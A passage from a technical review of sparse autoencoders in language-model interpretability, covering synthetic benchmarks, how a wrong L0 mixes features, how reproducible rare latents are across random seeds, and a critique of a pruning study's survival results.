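Choi and colleagues then kept this dictionary fixed and recalculated the activations sample by sample. The number of active latents fell to 70, and the correlation between activations and true feature sizes rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Most of the extra firings therefore came from the encoder. Two SAEs with the same decoder directions could have quite different firing-frequency histograms, and neither would necessarily match the true one.

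### A benchmark with correlated features

*SynthSAEBench* is closer to what researchers expect of a real model. It has 16,384 features, and an average of 34 are present in each sample. Its creators, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, generate each sample in three steps.

1. They draw a number from a bell curve for every feature, with slight correlations between features.
2. Each feature fires if its number is above Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), the level that a bell-curve number exceeds with probability pᵢ.
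3. They apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 family trees. A feature stays active only if its parent is active, and at most one child of each parent can be active at a time.

The last step would make many features rarer than intended, so they raise the starting probabilities to compensate.

The intended frequencies run from 40% down to 0.05%, a factor of 800, with a nominal Zipf exponent of 0.5. A pure power law with that exponent would span only a factor of 128 over 16,384 ranks, so the curve must be steeper than the exponent suggests, with an average slope of about −0.69 on logarithmic axes.

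The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that an SAE of this size learns roughly the 4,096 most common features and leaves out the other 12,288. For comparison, the paper includes an ideal SAE with the exact directions and activations of those 4,096 features.

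The histogram of this ideal SAE would be correct down to a certain frequency and then stop abruptly, leaving out the three quarters of features that are rarer. If an SAE trained on this data had a histogram that fell away gradually on the left, like the one Gao and colleagues found for real SAEs, that shape would have to come from the SAE, not the features.

In the tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, no SAE came close to perfect. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true feature directions best and had the highest F1, about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next, had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on recovering the features. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were nearly equal at an L0 of 20 or 25.

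Simple linear classifiers trained with the correct labels detected the 4,096 most common features with an average precision of 0.980 and recall of 0.968, so the information needed to detect them was present. A detector with those scores would underestimate a feature's frequency by only about 1%.

The ranking of SAE types is less certain. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on the same benchmark, Matryoshka came last. At an L0 of 20, its average best similarity was 0.31, compared with 0.64 for TopK, which the original tests did not include. The ranking evidently depends heavily on training details and the choice of score.

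When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the size of each feature vary more from sample to sample, the SAEs found the features' directions more accurately, but their F1 at detecting those features fell. Weak occurrences became hard to distinguish from interference, so a latent could represent the right feature and still fire at the wrong frequency.

### When L0 is wrong

On *SynthSAEBench*, raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision, and both changes raise firing frequencies. Most SAE types did well at an L0 of about 25, below the true value of 34. One likely reason is that the SAE has no latents for three quarters of the features. If each omitted feature occurs on at least 0.05% of samples, together they account for at least 6 of the 34 features active on an average sample.

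A wrong L0 also changes what the latents represent. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with five features that each occurred on 40% of samples, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five perfectly. When they started an SAE at that solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each picked up part of the first. When the correlations were negative, those latents picked up a negative part of it.

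They repeated the test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An L0 of 5 affected every latent, especially those for frequent features. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures but left many latents correct. Starting too low was also harder to correct than starting too high. An SAE whose L0 moved gradually from 20 to 11 learned the right features, while one that started at 2 kept many of its mistakes.

Training favors these mistakes because they improve reconstruction. At an L0 of 5, the squared error was 2.73 with the mixed latents and 4.88 with the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low, so training does not settle on it, wherever it starts.

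Too few latents can have the same effect, because a narrow SAE mixes correlated features into the latents it has. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this "feature hedging" in earlier work that *SynthSAEBench* cites.

The evidence from real models is less direct. SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, were best at identifying known concepts at an L0 of around 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. If the models actually use about 200 features per token, the latents in those SAEs fire on average less than half as often as they should. But the best L0 for identifying concepts may not equal the number of features the model uses.

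A single L0 may also not suit every latent. In BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others, because they all share one threshold.

### An invented example

Suppose feature A occurs on 10% of tokens, feature B occurs on 1%, and 80% of the tokens with B also have A. Then 9.2% of tokens have only A, 0.8% have both and 0.2% have only B. Both features have size 1, and their directions are at right angles.

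A correct SAE has one latent for each of the two features, and these latents fire on 10% and 1% of tokens. If L0 were too low, so that only one latent could fire on each token, the correct latents would leave out one feature wherever both are present, giving a total squared error of 0.8 per 100 tokens.

The error falls much lower, to about 0.09, if the SAE's first latent stays aligned with A and the second points between the two features, with a cosine similarity of 0.66 to A and 0.75 to B. The second latent can then reconstruct most of A and B together.

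If the second latent's encoder direction equals its decoder direction, its input is 1.41 when both features are present, 0.75 when only B is present, and 0.66 when only A is present. How often it fires depends on the activation rule.

| Latents and rule | First latent | Second latent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct latents, no limit | 10% | 1% |
| Mixed, one latent per token | 9.2% | 1% |
| Mixed, threshold of 0.9 | 10% | 0.8% |
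| Mixed, threshold of 0.7 | 10% | 1% |
| Mixed, threshold of 0.5 | 10% | 10.2% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the second latent fires whenever either feature is present, which is ten times as often as B occurs. At 0.7, it fires exactly as often as B occurs, even though its direction is nearly as close to A as to B. A latent can therefore have a plausible firing frequency without matching the feature.

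If the SAE has only one latent, the best direction is almost exactly A's. With a threshold of 0.5, that latent fires on 10% of tokens, and B does not appear in the histogram.

### Do these results apply to real models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe *SynthSAEBench* as a minimum standard. Its activations are sums of feature directions, as SAEs assume, so an SAE that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. The argument is good as long as the artificial data is no harder than real activations in other ways. They chose the number of dimensions to give about as much overlap between features as a billion features would have in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but nobody knows whether a billion is the right number. Choi and colleagues say it is unclear which of their settings best matches real activations, and TopK's score ranged from 0.18 to 0.98 across those settings.

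Success on artificial data is even harder to interpret. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, TopK was clearly the best type of sparse autoencoder on artificial data, but on Gemma 2 2B it had no clear advantage over versions with frozen random parts. They conclude that its success came from the simplified data.

Very rare features are also mostly untested. The rarest features in *SynthSAEBench* are meant to occur once in 2,000 samples, or about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples. Most latents in large SAEs for language models fire at far lower rates. Korznikov and colleagues included much rarer features, but only in their crowded 100-dimensional data.

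In all of these tests, the researchers choose the frequency distribution. *SynthSAEBench* relies partly on Ayonrinde's fit to SAE latents, so using the benchmark as evidence that features follow Zipf's law would be circular. Artificial data could still help if researchers trained SAEs on features with different frequency distributions, such as a power law and a log-normal, and checked whether the latents' histograms differed. If the histograms were alike, researchers could not use a real SAE's histogram to tell which distribution the model's features follow. Choi and colleagues already have SAEs for four Zipf exponents, but their scores compare directions and activations rather than the firing frequencies of features and latents.

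Features in real language models may also depend on one another in more complicated ways than hierarchies and slight correlations. Some may be continuous, and when an SAE divides a continuous feature's range among several latents, there may be no correct firing frequencies for those latents to recover.

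## Are rare latents reproducible, and do they matter to the model?

Rare latents are less likely than frequent ones to reappear when researchers retrain an SAE, although many do. They also tend to contribute less to the overall reconstruction, but that is weak evidence of how much they matter on the few tokens where they fire. One 2026 study found that rare latents survived damage to the language model far better than frequent ones, but this is probably due more to how the SAEs started training than to the model.

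Researchers can test whether a latent reflects the model in two ways. They can retrain the SAE from a different random seed and see whether the latent reappears, or they can remove the latent and see whether the model's output changes. Neither test is conclusive alone. For example, the ultralow-density cluster's shared encoder direction reappeared with a new seed, but nobody could interpret it.

### Retraining from a new seed

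Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. They then paired the two SAEs' latents one to one by cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

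Only 42% of the latents were shared between SAEs trained with different seeds, and the figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Some of these "orphans" were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

The shared fraction fell as Paulo and Belrose added latents or raised k, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found the same difference on GPT-2. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the retrained SAEs contain a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% do. The table shows their results for SAEs with 16,384 latents.

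| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.83 | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 3.4% | 62% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.89 | 9.7% | 52% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 9.8% | 52% |

The most reproducible SAEs had the worst reconstruction. About 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of training.

The effect of width is less consistent than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. When Gerasimov and colleagues widened TopK SAEs from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents rose from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% in one layer of GPT-2.

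They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and few of those latents were stable across seeds. Stability across seeds can therefore distinguish a trained model from an untrained one where interpretability scores may not.

### Do rarer latents recur less?

*Position* gives the clearest breakdown by frequency. It compares TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds, pairing latents by decoder direction and averaging the pairs' similarity within each frequency band.

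| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Similarity rises steadily with frequency, but even the rarest band scores far above the roughly 0.15 expected for the best match among unrelated random directions. Similarity varies widely within the rarer bands, with a standard deviation of almost 0.3, so frequency is a poor predictor of whether a particular latent will be reproduced.

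A shortage of examples could explain part of the trend. These SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, in which a latent from the rarest band would fire only about 50 to 1,200 times. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using the same definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose. The shared fraction rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million, while reconstruction was already close to the reference. They did not break these figures down by firing frequency.

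*Position* offers another explanation, which is that an SAE gives disproportionately few latents to rare features. In one artificial data set, 800 features formed ten groups of 80, and the groups' frequencies followed Zipf's law. The SAE had only 80 latents, and the number it gave each group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4. That works out at about 38 latents for the most common group and one or two for the rarest. If one or two latents have to represent 80 features, different runs can easily settle on different features or mixtures of them.

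Having too many latents also makes runs differ. When an SAE in *Position* had 160 latents for 80 equally common features, its latents matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but the latents from two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Several different latents could represent each feature well, and training did not always produce the same ones in each run.

This may help explain a puzzling result from Paulo and Belrose. In their SAEs, the most frequent latents recurred in all nine runs and the rarest appeared in only one, as in *Position*. But between these extremes, many orphans fired more often than latents that every run shared. Some of those orphans could be pieces of common features that each run divided differently. The two studies also used different parts of the model and different widths, and *Position* chose the training settings that gave the most consistent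 latents.

The difference in frequency between stable and unstable latents can be small. In the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones and 0.39% for all latents, so the unstable ones were hardly rare. The two groups differed more in what they responded to. Among latents with reasonably accurate explanations, 39% of the explanations for unstable latents mentioned a "substring", such as "wr" at the start of a word, compared with 11% for stable ones.

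A latent that does not reappear in another training run may still have represented something in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from different runs span much the same subspace, as an earlier study reported for dense latents. They reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in all directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Latents for the 80 reappeared in almost every run, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each run recovered the plane, but with latents pointing in different directions within it.

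### Why comparisons have to allow for frequency

Researchers can also match latents by when they fire. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) does this on Pythia-70M, comparing ordinary SAEs with SAEs in which each decoder direction can use only a few entries of the activation vector, chosen at random before training. The study therefore tests agreement between two designs rather than between reruns of one.

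The Jaccard overlap of two latents is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. A latent counted as novel if its overlap with every latent in the ordinary SAEs was below 0.1, and as shared if its overlap with any of them was above 0.5. Novel latents typically fired on 0.8% to 1.0% of tokens and shared ones on 2.5% or more. Each SAE of 4,096 latents had only 20 to 57 shared ones, so their typical frequency is uncertain.

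Frequency affects this measure even if the latents have nothing to do with each other. If two latents fire independently on fractions p and q of tokens, their expected overlap is about

pq / (p + q − pq)

Two latents that each fire on 30% of tokens would overlap by 0.18 by chance, enough to avoid the "novel" label. At 1% each, the overlap would be 0.005. Splitting a latent also lowers the overlap. If one SAE has a single San Francisco latent and another divides the same firings equally among eleven, each of the eleven overlaps the original by only 0.09 and counts as novel.

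Mendoza-Smith therefore replaced each latent's firings with a random set of the same number of tokens. In two SAEs, 97% to 100% of these random sets counted as novel, compared with 85% and 60% of the real latents. Mendoza-Smith concludes that rarity explains a substantial part of the apparent novelty. However, the real latents overlapped with the ordinary SAE more than chance would predict. For comparison, 68% of latents counted as novel between two ordinary SAEs with different seeds.

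The random sets show how unrelated latents would score, but not whether rare latents are less likely to have a true counterpart. Researchers could test this by planting counterparts of known accuracy at each frequency and checking how often the measure finds them.

### Frequency and importance

How often a latent fires is different from how much it contributes. Gao and colleagues define a latent's importance as its average squared activation over all tokens, or

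importance = firing frequency × average squared activation when it fires

This approximates how much the reconstruction error would rise without the latent. If a latent has activation f and decoder direction d, removing it changes the squared error on that token by

f² + 2f d·(x − x̂)

In a well-trained SAE with no L1 penalty, the second term should average about zero, because otherwise making the latent slightly stronger or weaker would reduce the error. That leaves the average of f².

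Because importance depends on the square of the activation, a latent that fires once in a million tokens can be as important as one that fires once in a thousand if its activations are about 32 times as strong. The first-token latent in GPT-2 small, for example, has an activation close to 14.7 on first tokens and usually much smaller activations elsewhere. If the average squared activation elsewhere were 1, first tokens would supply about 92% of the latent's importance while making up only 5% of its firings.

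Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of importance looks more like a Laplace distribution than a bell curve. With the same standard deviation, a Laplace distribution has about five times as many values more than three standard deviations above the mean. A few latents therefore matter far more to reconstruction than a bell curve would suggest. But the two separate histograms do not show which latents these are or how many are rare.

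Importance still averages over all tokens, so a large effect on a few tokens may barely change it. If a latent fires once in a million tokens, and removing it makes the correct next token about seven times less likely when it fires, the model's prediction loss rises by 2 on those tokens but by only 0.000002 on average. Removing a latent that fires on 20% of tokens might add just 0.0001 to the loss on each of them. That would raise the average ten times as much without noticeably changing any prediction. The Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues studied is a real, though less extreme, example of a rare latent with a large effect.

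### Removing groups of latents

Gerasimov and colleagues came closest to testing removal by frequency. They removed random groups of stable and unstable latents from their GPT-2 SAEs, taking four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often. By their averages, the unstable group then had about 1.6 times as many total firings as the stable group.

Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage than removing the stable ones, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. Lower frequency cannot explain this, so unstable latents must matter less per firing, at least on average. Stable latents more often had very strong activations, which may be part of the reason. The experiment does not show that rare latents are unimportant, because it grouped latents by stability rather than frequency.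 A rare but stable latent might matter a lot on the tokens where it fires.

### Do rare latents survive pruning?

Pruning a language model means setting some of its weights to zero, usually to reduce the computing resources needed to run it. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained TopK SAEs on three models with one to two billion parameters, before and after pruning. One pruning method removed the smallest weights, and the other, Wanda, removed weights based on both their size and how active their inputs usually are.

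A latent counted as surviving if it and a latent in the pruned model's SAE were each other's nearest neighbors by decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The researchers sorted the original latents into fifths by firing frequency and compared survival rates.

| Model and pruning | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, smallest 30% of weights | 76% | 15% |
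| Gemma 3 1B, smallest 50% of weights | 22.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% | 65% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% | 96% | 57% |

The rank correlation between frequency and survival was −1.0 in 11 of 17 conditions. Each correlation uses only five points, one for each fifth of the latents. A value of −1.0 therefore means that survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth to the most frequent, not that frequency perfectly predicts which latents survive. A fall at every step would happen by chance once in 120 times.

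Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning disrupts frequent latents more easily because they encode generic information that depends on many shared weights, whereas rare latents depend on more specialized sets of weights.

The SAEs' starting weights offer a simpler explanation. Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference in every condition. SAEs with different seeds shared only 1% to 4% of their latents on the same model, while the SAEs for an original and a lightly pruned model shared 50% to 80%. Borobia and colleagues take this gap to confirm that they were measuring real effects of pruning, but it would also appear if many latents had stayed close to a shared starting point. Rare latents receive the fewest training updates, so they would stay closest to that point and appear to survive pruning best.

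The second row of the table supports this explanation. Removing half of Gemma's weights by size ruined the model, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 64 to over a million. Yet 22.5% of the rarest latents "survived". When autoencoders were trained on the intact model with different seeds, only 2.7% of all latents matched. Even if every match had been in the rarest fifth, only 13.5% of that fifth would have matched. It is hard to see why rare features would survive pruning that ruined the model better than they survive a change of seed.

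Short training probably made the problem worse. These SAEs trained on only 1.5 million different tokens, less than the smallest amount tested by Ghosh and colleagues, at which only 2% of latents matched the reference. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar risk in Gemma Scope, whose creators told them that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. This could inflate matches between layers.

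If this explanation is right, the pruning study does not contradict the evidence that rare latents recur less across seeds. Rare latents would move less from their starting directions, so they would match well between two SAEs only if the SAEs had the same initialization. Training the original and pruned models' SAEs from different seeds and for much longer would test this.

Borobia and colleagues also removed latents one at a time, and those that survived best had almost the same effect as those that survived worst, with 100 latents in each group. In the original Gemma 3 model, for example, the output changed by 0.695 for one group and 0.696 for the other. But they appear to have compared the untouched model with one running on an SAE reconstruction that lacked the latent, so most of the change could come from the SAE's ordinary reconstruction error, which would be the same for both groups.

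They also averaged over all 64 test passages, including those where the latent didn't fire. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens would probably not fire at all in these passages, which contain about 16,000 tokens in total. A better test would compare the reconstruction with and without each latent, using only passages where it fires, and plot the effect against firing frequency.
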